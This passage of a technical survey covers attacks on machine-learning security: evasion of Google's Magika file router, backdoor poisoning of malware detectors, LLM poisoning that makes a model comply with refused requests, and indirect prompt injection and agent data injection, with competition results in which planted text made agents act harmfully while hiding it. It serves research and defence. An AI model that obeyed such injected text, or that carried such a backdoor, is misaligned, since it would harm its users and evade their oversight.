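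The other method, similarity unpairing, comes from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Attacks transfer well when a small change pushes both models' answers in the same direction. The developer therefore fine-tunes the public model to minimise

classification loss + λ · similarity between the two models' gradients

where λ sets how much the second term counts. For Magika this reduced transfer from the public model with little loss of accuracy. An attacker who trained more models with the same formula could again overcome much of the protection.

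Google deployed a defence based on encryption. AES, a standard cipher, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes over several rounds, using a secret key. Gmail's new model reads the file's bytes after a single round, and Google trained it on bytes scrambled in the same way. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't predict how changing a byte in the file will change what the model reads. Further rounds would hide more, but they would destroy the patterns the model needs and sharply reduce its accuracy.

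Nasr and colleagues attacked this defence with 512 substitute models, each with its own key. Changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, whereas changing five had succeeded 90% of the time against the original model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. One round of AES is less secure than the full cipher, so the evidence for the defence comes from these measurements and not from a proof. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works here because file types differ so strongly that their patterns survive some scrambling. It is unclear whether it would also work for a model that classifies files as malicious or safe.

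### Is "no longer the weakest link" good enough?

No known defence makes a model immune to adversarial inputs, so Nasr and colleagues aim only to make the router hard enough to fool that it is "no longer the weakest link" in the scanner. Once disguising the malware itself is easier, attackers will do that instead, and further work on the router would add little.

This is a sensible way to spend a security budget, but the study can't show that Google reached the goal. That would require comparing the effort needed to fool the router with the effort needed to evade the specialised scanners. Nasr and colleagues measured only the number of changed bytes, which they acknowledge doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. Nobody inspects a PDF's comments, so changing 500 bytes there may be as easy as changing five, and most common binary formats can accommodate more than 1,000 changed bytes. With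 enough changes, even random ones begin to fool the defended model.

A 20% success rate is also substantial for an attacker who can send many files. With the invented catch rates above, such an attack would let about 19% of malicious files through, compared with 2.8% without it.

The 20% also applies only to transfer attacks. An attacker can test files on Gmail itself, and Nasr and colleagues found that attacking the defended model directly worked better than transfer. In the Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues, a few queries to the target helped the attacker more than a finished file made on a substitute. Independent tests of the defence would be useful, since seven of the study's ten authors had helped write the original Magika paper.

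### Publishing the weights of a security model

The Gmail attack was easy partly because Google had published the parameters, or weights, of the model it used. Hong and colleagues had measured a similar danger with image classifiers. When a company releases a small version of a model that it runs on its servers, adversarial images made on the small version can fool the large one up to 100% of the time. If an attacker still needs to query the large model, having the small version reduces the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 100.

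Jana and Shmatikov, in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, give reasons to doubt that secrecy would have been much better. Before Magika, they tested 36 antivirus scanners, most of them closed products, and found 45 ways to exploit how scanners identify and read files. Every scanner was vulnerable to some of them. Three also worked against Gmail's scanner of the time, although the researchers didn't know which product it was. They call secrecy of the file-processing logic "a weak defense". The Cylance bypass supports this, since Skylight Cyber extracted an encrypted model from the product itself.

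Publication also brings in outside testers. In July 2024, *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* (lebr0nli, 2024) reported a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with complete confidence. A maintainer replied that the next version already identified the file correctly, but that protecting Magika against all such attacks was "likely an impossible task". Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that open models let researchers study real systems and develop better defences, although they withheld their own attack code to keep it from criminals.

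The deployed defence is a compromise between the two positions. Google can publish the architecture, the training method and one set of weights, as long as it keeps Gmail's key and weights secret. This resembles ordinary cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. If the key leaks, the company can replace it by training a new model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the public version gives an attacker no advantage against Gmail. They do not claim that the defence stops adversarial files made on unrelated models.

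The compromise protects Gmail better than it protects other users of Magika. According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), people were downloading the tool more than a million times a month by November 2025. Anyone who uses the downloaded model to route files is still exposed to white-box attacks, because its weights are public. They could train a private version, but many won't have the data or be able to put in the effort.

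### What Google gained from the model

Google adopted Magika because its older, handwritten rules for identifying file types were missing some files. Google's *Magika* (2024), the post announcing the release, reports that the model identified file types 50% more accurately than those rules across hundreds of billions of files a week. As a result, Google could send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends the scanners for Microsoft Office malware several million files a day that would not have reached them using existing tools or file extensions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much malware the scanners caught.

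The gains depend heavily on the format. Magika's average F1 score was 99% on a benchmark of 1.2 million files, 12 points above the best older tool on the types that tool supported. For VBA, the language of Office macros, the improvement was 49 points. PDFs and Windows programs showed no improvement because older tools already scored 100% on them. The Gmail test therefore involved a PDF, a type for which Magika added no measured accuracy on ordinary files.

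Gmail would not necessarily have been safer without the model, because older file-type tools are also easy to fool. The researchers had to fool those tools as well to get their PDF through. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found 15 real attack campaigns that used polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. It cites an earlier test in which four commercial products missed all 199 malicious polyglots, probably because they identified each file as a harmless image and never examined the program inside. Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise polyglots. It reached an F1 score of 99.2%, compared with 93.3% for the best existing tool, but they did not test it against an attacker trying to fool the network itself.

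The risk also depends on how Gmail combines its routers. If it sends a file to every scanner that any router suggests, adding Magika can only widen the coverage, and an attacker has to fool all the routers at once. If Magika can overrule the others, it can send a file to the wrong scanner even when the old rules would have routed it correctly. Nasr and colleagues don't describe the exact rule, but they write that Gmail ultimately relied on Magika for the file types it identified better than the older tools, which made Magika the router an attacker most needed to fool for those types.

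## Corrupting the data that malware detectors learn from

An attacker who alters a malicious file to get it past a detector may have to repeat the work for the next file, because the detector itself hasn't changed. Poisoning the training data takes more effort at first, but the resulting detector may let through many different malicious files. Malware detectors are vulnerable to poisoning because their makers retrain them regularly, partly on files that strangers submit.

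### How a stranger's file becomes training data

A good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it comes in many versions and includes programs that companies write for their own use. Security companies therefore get many files from sharing platforms such as VirusTotal and may add smaller sets that their own staff have vetted. They also collect files from their customers' computers, as *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out.

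Whoever builds the training set labels files based on the verdicts of a platform's antivirus engines. EMBER, a widely used public dataset on Windows programs, labels a file malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it. For a set of Android apps, Yang, Chen and colleagues required only four. They counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it, and left out apps flagged by one to three engines.

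An attacker who wants a file mislabeled therefore has to fool engines that other companies run. The attacker may also be able to influence which files the company selects, since nobody can inspect every upload and some detectors rely on software to pick out the unusual ones.

### Three aims and a two-level problem

Poisoning can serve three aims. An attacker can make the model less accurate overall. They can make it miss one specific piece of malware, such as a program they plan to send to a particular company. Or they can plant a backdoor, so that the model classifies any malware containing the attacker's trigger as safe.

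An ordinary accuracy test will reveal a badly degraded model. It is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, and just as unlikely to reveal an attack that makes the detector miss one particular file, because the test set probably doesn't contain that file. The backdoor is the most useful of the three attacks to someone who keeps producing malware, since they can add the trigger to programs they write later.

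All three aims fit one formula. Let D be the clean training data and P the files the attacker adds. The defender trains on both together, which gives the parameters

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ L( f(x; θ), y ) over all (x, y) in D and P

The attacker chooses P, from the files they are able to supply, so as to

maximise G( θ*(P) )

where G measures what the attacker gains from the trained model. For degradation, G is the model's average loss on ordinary files. For a single target, it is the loss on that one file. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered malware that passes, minus a penalty for any change in the verdicts on files without the trigger.

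Researchers call this a two-level (or bilevel) problem because the attacker's choice depends on the result of the defender's optimisation. Testing a different P means training another model, whereas in evasion the parameters are fixed and the attacker can test a change by scoring one file. Nobody can train a model for every possible set of files, so in practice attackers use shortcuts to guess which files will work.

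### Planting a trigger in correctly labelled files

An attacker who can't set labels can still plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to harmless programs and uploading them. The engines correctly label these programs as harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 files in a training set share an unusual combination of header values, and that half of them are malicious, so the combination doesn't help the model distinguish malware from harmless files. An attacker then uploads 6,000 harmless programs with the same combination. Now 6,050 of the 6,100 training files that have it, or 99.2%, are harmless, and training will tend to lower the malware score of any file that has these values. If the attacker later gives malware the same header values, the model is more likely to classify it as harmless, even though every label in the training set is correct.

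The malware also keeps its suspicious features, which push the score back up. Severi and colleagues explain that the trigger outweighs these features more easily if the attacker supplies many poisoned files, if few other files resemble them, or if the model is already uncertain about files of that kind. To find good triggers, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushed a model's score up or down. One of their strategies picks influential features and sets them to values for which the model has little evidence. Another, called Combined, builds the trigger from values that often occur together in real harmless files. These triggers have to outweigh more ordinary data, but the poisoned files are much harder to distinguish from that data.

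### Backdoors in Windows, PDF and Android detectors

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER's training set of 600,000 files, half of them malicious, so a 1% poisoning rate meant using 6,000 harmless programs as poison. They then tested the poisoned model on malware that a clean model had caught, with the trigger added.

With a trigger of eight features out of 2,351, the most effective strategy left a LightGBM detector, which combines many decision trees, catching less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger. Poisoning 0.25% of the training data, or 1,500 files, was enough to make the detector worse than random guessing on this malware. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network resisted the attack better, and its detection rate depended more on the size of the trigger. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it caught about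 5% of the malware with a 32-feature trigger and less than 1% with a 128-feature trigger.

These results assume an attacker who can change any feature, which is impossible if the program must still work. EMBER computes most of its features by hashing, so it is hard to edit a program to produce a chosen value, and many of the other features depend on one another. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could set 17 features. The table shows how much malware containing the trigger the LightGBM detector still caught, with 1% of the training data poisoned, as they placed tighter limits on the attacker.

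| What the attacker had | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|
| Control of any feature, full access to the model | under 3% |
| Control of 17 features, queries to the model | 44.6% |
| Control of 17 features, a substitute model | 54.5% |
| Control of 17 features, a substitute model, a fifth of the training data, a Combined trigger | about 89% |

The weakest attacker did better with more poison. When it made up 4% of the training data, the detector missed about 40% of the triggered malware. The attack also worked on other file formats. A PDF detector caught only 21% of triggered malware when 1.5% of its training data was poisoned, and an Android detector caught only 43% at 2%.

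Severi and colleagues also ran samples of the altered Windows files in a test environment. The harmless programs always kept their harmless label, but only 61–66% of the altered malware still did its damage. An attacker can discard the broken files, so these failures matter less than they would to someone who needed one particular program to work.

### Protecting one malware family

A backdoor that works for every piece of malware changes the model substantially, so a defender may be able to detect it. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested Severi's attack against MNTD, a method that trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another model to tell the two groups apart. MNTD distinguished backdoored from clean detectors with an AUC of 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

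But a malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* therefore looks for a trigger that works only when combined with traits that members of one malware family already share. The attacker wants the model to pass malware from that family when it carries the trigger, but still classify other malware and harmless apps correctly when they carry it.

The attack handles the two-level problem by alternating between its halves on the attacker's own computer:

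- With the model fixed, adjust the trigger m to minimise (errors on these three goals) + λ · (number of features in m).
- With the trigger fixed, retrain the model to minimise (loss on triggered harmless apps) + ν · (loss on clean files).

The constants λ and ν set how much weight is given to keeping the trigger small and to keeping behaviour on clean files normal. After many rounds, the attacker discards the local model and submits the harmless apps containing the trigger to the real supply of training data.

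Yang, Chen and colleagues tried this with ten malware families from a set of 149,534 Android apps. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps. In six of the families, more than 90% of the malware carrying the trigger got past the detector. The lowest rate was 74%, for the largest family. The trigger was less selective than intended, since 9% to 66% of other malware carrying it also got past. Even so, MNTD and three other defences failed to detect the backdoor reliably.

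The attacker in this test had the full training data and a model of the same design as the target. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the success rate stayed at 95% for one malware family but fell to 75% and 49% for two others. The attack is also harder in real apps, because the code fragments that carry the trigger add other features. Yang, Chen and colleagues report that the attack still worked with such fragments but became slightly easier to detect.

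### A share of the data, or a number of files?

Poisoning 1% of a commercial training set would take 100,000 programs if the set held 10 million files, and a million if it held 100 million. At a hypothetical rate of 10,000 uploads a day, an attacker would need 100 days to supply a million, and the company would have to select all of them for training. Poisoning even 0.1% of the larger set would take 100,000 files. If the success of poisoning depends on the share of files poisoned rather than the number, detectors with the largest training sets are the hardest to poison.

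It may depend on the number of files instead. Severi and colleagues varied the amount of poison but kept each detector's training set the same size, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but for language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish.

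About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size tested, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The larger models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents.

This backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. It did not make the model leak information, write malicious code or obey an attacker. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would persist through the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a related experiment, the trigger switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

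They found the same pattern in a more harmful case. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger made it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even as the clean set grew from 1,000 to 100,000. But outsiders can't write to a company's fine-tuning data as easily as to the public web.

This result is a reason to doubt that a malware detector is safe merely because its training set is huge. It does not show that 250 files could poison any detector. The author of a poisoned web page writes both the trigger and the text that should follow it, which effectively serves as the label, whereas someone who uploads a program supplies only the program.

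### When the labelling engines make mistakes

Clean-label attacks assume that the engines get every label right. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) studied what happens when altered malware fools the engine that labels it. They ran several attack tools on real Windows malware and collected 44,347 altered files sorted by family, and 33,596 sorted by type, such as trojan or spyware. They then added some of the altered files to the training data, labelled a chosen fraction τ of them as harmless, and retrained detectors.

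With the family set, a clean detector missed 26.1% of altered malware it had not seen in training. When the researchers' mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 in both cases. The detector probably learned to associate the marks left by the attack tools with harmless software, so the result resembles a backdoor even though nobody designed a trigger.

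When the same files were labelled correctly (τ = 0), the retrained detectors missed fewer altered files than the clean one did, and this mostly held at τ = 0.1. With the family set, the harm outweighed the benefit once a fifth of the labels were wrong. With the type set, this happened at a somewhat higher fraction, but the clean detector already missed 72.9% of the altered files.

Reaching τ = 1 would be difficult in practice. Files made to fool EMBER's published detector often failed to fool leading commercial products. A rule that accepts a file as harmless only when no engine flags it would exclude most of them, and it would have excluded every altered file that Dautartas and colleagues submitted to VirusTotal. The 92.8% also comes from a set with little variety, and a clean detector trained on that set caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type set. Košťál and Jureček did not check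 that the altered files still ran, so some may have been broken.

### False positives as a weapon

An attacker can also poison a detector so that it flags harmless files. The attacker copies distinctive parts of a popular program into malware and uploads many versions. Antivirus engines correctly label these as malicious, and a detector trained on them may treat the popular program's parts as signs of malware. If the detector quarantines a file that Windows needs, it can disable the computers it protects. Repeated false alarms may also lead the operator to raise the threshold for flagging files.

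A similar trick can hide malware. Severi and colleagues describe an early attack on systems that wrote signatures for network worms. The attacker put conspicuous but irrelevant features into the samples the system learned from, then left those features out of the worm they meant to spread. This "red herring" attack didn't require control over labels either.

MITRE ATLAS (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a real case of suspicious uploads to VirusTotal. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples arrived within a short time, all with equivalent text strings, according to *VirusTotal Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's summary of the case. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the samples had the same compile time and that somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites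 a program's code, to turn one original into many variants.

Beek, one of the McAfee researchers, reports in *added VirusTotal case-study* that several vendors began to label the variants as members of the ransomware family, even though most of the variants wouldn't run. The case study concludes that they poisoned the data from which models learned to recognise the family. The labels are good evidence that junk files entered the shared supply and that engines accepted them. They don't show how much worse any detector became, and blocking a broken program harms nobody. The uploads alone also don't show whether somebody wanted to damage detectors or was only trying out the rewriting tool.

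Antivirus companies could also have a motive to corrupt their competitors' data. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, alleged it had altered harmless files to look infected and submitted them to VirusTotal so that rival products would flag the originals. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. Reuters did not name the former employees, so outsiders could do little to check their account.

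### Attacking the software that selects unusual files

Because malware changes over time, some defenders add a drift detector, a second model that finds files unlike the training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual files and can add them to the next training set. An attacker then has to fool the malware detector and also keep the file from looking unusual enough to be inspected.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on both models together. It assumed that analysts would inspect the 500 most unusual files in a month and catch any malware among them. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and computed one set of changes to add to every malicious file.

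Larger changes made the malware detector easier to fool but could make the whole attack less successful. One of the drift detectors, CADE, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures its distance d from the centre of each class. With d̃ as the median distance for that class's training files and b as a constant, its anomaly score is

| d − d̃ | / ( b · d̃ )

A file counts as unusual if this score is high for every class. The malware detector could classify heavily altered malware as harmless, but CADE sent it to the analysts because it lay far from the centre of the harmless class.

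Transcendent, the other drift detector, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between malicious and harmless files. Malware that has been altered to lie far on the harmless side can look like a typical harmless file. One drift detector may therefore flag an alteration that the other misses, which gives an attacker a reason to find out which one the defender uses.

To poison the training data, the researchers made the same changes to harmless files and added those files to it. When the changes were small, poisoning was moderately more successful than evasion alone. Against the malware detector alone, 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate on Windows malware from 77.7% to 85.5%, and 4,000 raised it on Android malware from 72.1% to 87.8%. With the largest changes, all the altered Windows malware passed even without poisoning.

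When the attack also had to get past the drift detector CADE, adding more poison could reduce its success. CADE's model has to reconstruct each training file from a short list of numbers, so it must keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. Room near the centre of the harmless class is limited, and the model moved files with the trigger further out. In one Windows test, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. A larger model with more room showed no such increase in the matching test.

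Defenders can't rely on this effect, because an attacker can use less poison. The test also gave both sides unrealistic advantages. Every file added at retraining came from the attacker, which no real attacker could expect. The analysts inspected 500 of the month's 6,212 Windows files, or about 8%, and never made a mistake. A company that receives millions of files could not inspect nearly as large a share.

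### Defences and what each can catch

A company that records where each training file came from (its provenance) can limit how many files it takes from one source and give more weight to publishers it knows. An attacker can respond by opening many accounts. Very strict limits would also exclude much of the varied harmless software that companies use the sharing platforms to collect.

Another option is to wait before finalising a file's label, so that engines have time to recognise new malware. This should help against the mislabelling that Košťál and Jureček studied, where the attacker's files became useful training data once they were correctly labelled. It does not help against a trigger in harmless programs, because their labels were right from the start. Waiting also keeps the newest malware out of the training set, which is a serious drawback for a detector that has to keep up with change.

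Severi and colleagues tried to filter out the poisoned files before training. Their best filter, which looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger used unusual values. It also removed roughly 11,000 to 15,000 clean harmless files from a set of 300,000, a loss a company might accept. Against Combined triggers, it found only about 200 of the 6,000. The researchers also had to reduce the data to the 32 most important features first. With the full set of features, the filter found about 1% of the poisoned files.

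A defender can also examine the finished model with trigger search, which looks for a small pattern that makes the model put files of every kind in one class. This search is likely to miss a family-specific backdoor, because the trigger doesn't work on most other malware. Searching separately for each family would be more thorough, but the Android set alone contained 400 families, and an attacker's newest family might not be among them.

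A model with a backdoor can still score well on held-out files, which played no part in training. In Košťál and Jureček's experiment, for example, the backdoor left the F1 score unchanged. A better test set would include malware altered with many different tools, and the company would have to collect it from sources the attacker can't write to. Even then, testing would reveal a planted trigger only by luck.

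Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned data first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. If analysts later catch malware that carries a trigger, they can search the stored training files for the same pattern, remove the matches and retrain the detector. This only works if the company has kept the files. Records of where each file came from would also help it find other files from the same source.

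## Prompt injection, and malware that addresses the model analysing it

A paragraph of ordinary text can be enough to manipulate a language model that reads it as part of a task. Poisoning a malware detector, by contrast, requires an attacker to get files into its training data and wait for the next retraining. The injected text may be in an email, a web page, a code comment or a sign in front of a robot's camera. It may also be inside malware, because analysts now use language models to explain what suspicious programs do.

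### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted into numbers. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a document, the software joins the developer's instructions s, the user's request u and the document d into one sequence. The model then computes

p( next token | s, u, d )

for every possible next token. Every token in s, u and d can affect the result.

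The software also puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to follow the text after some markers and to use the text after others only as information. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learned how to treat them from examples, so it can fail on an unusual input, just as a malware detector can. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this learned separation with traditional software, which keeps code strictly apart from data.

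Designers can't cut off the document's influence, because a summary has to depend on the document. They also can't train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because a user may want an assistant to work through a to-do list in a shared note. But if a stranger adds a line to that note, it looks like all the others.

### Direct and indirect injection, and three attacks that resemble them

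Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker talks to the model, or indirect, where the attacker plants text that the model reads while working for somebody else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising this distinction. Greshake and colleagues studied the indirect form in real applications.

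In a jailbreak, the user wants an answer the model's maker forbids, such as instructions for building a weapon. An indirect injection usually harms the user, and it may cause an action the maker permits, such as forwarding an email. A model that refuses every dangerous question can therefore still follow an injected instruction. The terms overlap for direct attacks, and Choi, Kim and colleagues count jailbreaks as a kind of direct injection.

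An adversarial input makes the model misjudge what the input is, whereas a model that follows an injected instruction may be mistaken only about whose wishes the text expresses. An attacker can combine the two by using a method such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for the wording of an injection.

SQL injection is easier to prevent than prompt injection, partly because the attacker has to type the exact character that the database's parser reads as the end of the data, and a programmer can make the parser treat that character as ordinary text. A language model has no such parser. Choi, Kim and colleagues found that it may treat a rough imitation of a boundary as a real one, which makes another kind of attack possible.

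### False data instead of a command

Suppose an assistant fetches a user's mail as a list in which each entry has a sender and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, so the assistant can normally rely on it, but the body can contain any text. An attacker can write a message whose body imitates the end of one entry and the start of another, with a colleague's name as the sender of the second. The model may then interpret this single message as two, the second apparently from the colleague.

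Choi, Kim and colleagues call this agent data injection. Let I be the instructions, T the data the system vouches for, U the data outsiders can write, and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. An ordinary injection succeeds when the model behaves as if A were part of the instructions:

f( I, T, U + A ) ≈ f( I + A, T, U )

The newer attack succeeds when the model behaves as if A were part of the trusted data:

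f( I, T, U + A ) ≈ f( I, T + A, U )

The agent still does the task the user gave it, but uses false information, so the planted text doesn't have to look like an order.

The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. When the data was in JSON, a common format for structured records, the models returned the attacker's false value in 31.3% to 43.3% of the attacks. With summaries of web pages, the range was 33.3% to 100%. Even when the attacker's imitation of JSON was inexact, with dollar signs in place of the required quotation marks, GPT-5.2 gave the false value 38.8% of the time. Escaping special characters, the usual remedy for SQL injection, therefore gives little protection. Removing them stopped most of the attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed, and accuracy on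 harmless JSON questions fell from over 81% to about 70%.

The attacker in these tests knew the data format. That is realistic for open-source tools and for programs that run on the attacker's own computer, but formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to discover.

### A public competition

Most tests still concern planted commands. In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a large public test as a three-week competition. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, 15 had it work on program code, and eight had it operate a graphical interface through screenshots and mouse clicks.

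Participants could plant text in one place an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email or a product review. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without giving any sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to summarise urgent mail. The planted text has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A user who sees only the summary would have no reason to check.

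About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. The rates by model cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a trial round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and at least one attack worked on it in every scenario. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%. Anthropic's Claude models had some of the lowest rates, with 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, though Opus 4.5 still failed in 13 scenarios. Across all models, attacks succeeded most often in scenarios involving tools (4.8%), followed by graphical interfaces (3.1%) and code (2.5%).

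A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi.

Dziemian and colleagues also saved 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses can therefore start with attacks that work on the most resistant one.

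Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn and do not measure how often attacks succeed in practice. Participants could see the conversation before writing their text and knew which action the agent had to take, whereas real attackers usually have to guess both.

In another respect the rates may be too low, because they average over all participants, including beginners and people trying out ideas. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a different Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks. In that test, a single attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, about nine times the model's rate in the competition.

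### Newer figures from developers

Newer models resist known attacks better. On the saved attacks from the competition, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's system card, the safety document it publishes with each model. In a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's own browser software.

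A model that resists attacks in one kind of work may not resist them in another. According to VentureBeat's account of the system card for Opus 4.6, an earlier model, attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

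Buyers can't easily compare how well companies' models resist prompt injection, because the companies don't report the same tests. In mid-2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of work and for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score against known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google's safety documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no prompt injection test.

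Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains one of the few comparisons of models from many developers. The AI company Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and ten others whose parameters are public. Each attack placed the same message, written as if it came from the user, in something the agent read. Reflection then repeated the test with a short policy in the developer's instructions that told the model to treat everything its tools return as data. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on five of the models, out of 949 episodes for each model and setting.

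| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

A few sentences of instruction helped a lot here and barely affected how many ordinary tasks these models completed. But every attack used the same message, and Reflection states that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

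A low rate can also have causes other than good security. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another model in the comparison, seldom fell for the attack partly because it completed few tasks of any kind. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores recognition of an attack separately from its outcome, and reports that agents which avoided harm had often failed to notice the attack. Such an agent may have been lucky, and a small change to the task might change the result.

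### What a low rate means when the attacker can try again

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%, and sending 300 emails costs almost nothing. An attacker who doesn't care who falls victim can also send one message to many people. If 10,000 assistants read it and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate in a test of an Anthropic model against an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a meaningful risk.

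The published figures for repeated attempts show that real tries are not independent. The single-try rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a summary of the Opus 5 system card by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The last column applies the formula to the single-try rate.

| Model and test | One try | Several tries, measured | Several tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
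| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an invented case with ten scenarios, each try works 10% of the time in one scenario and never in the other nine, so the average is 1% per try. After 100 tries, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak scenario and nowhere else, so the overall rate is about 10%, far below the 63% that the formula predicts from the average. The lower overall rate does not reduce the risk to someone whose assistant is in the weak scenario. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better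 than one who repeats the same kind of attempt.

Even if all n independent attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one attempt, that upper limit is 2.3%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts on one assistant failed, which by the same rule puts the rate below about 0.05%. But these limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Though Willison thinks training has made injections much harder, he still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

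### Training, filters and attackers who adapt

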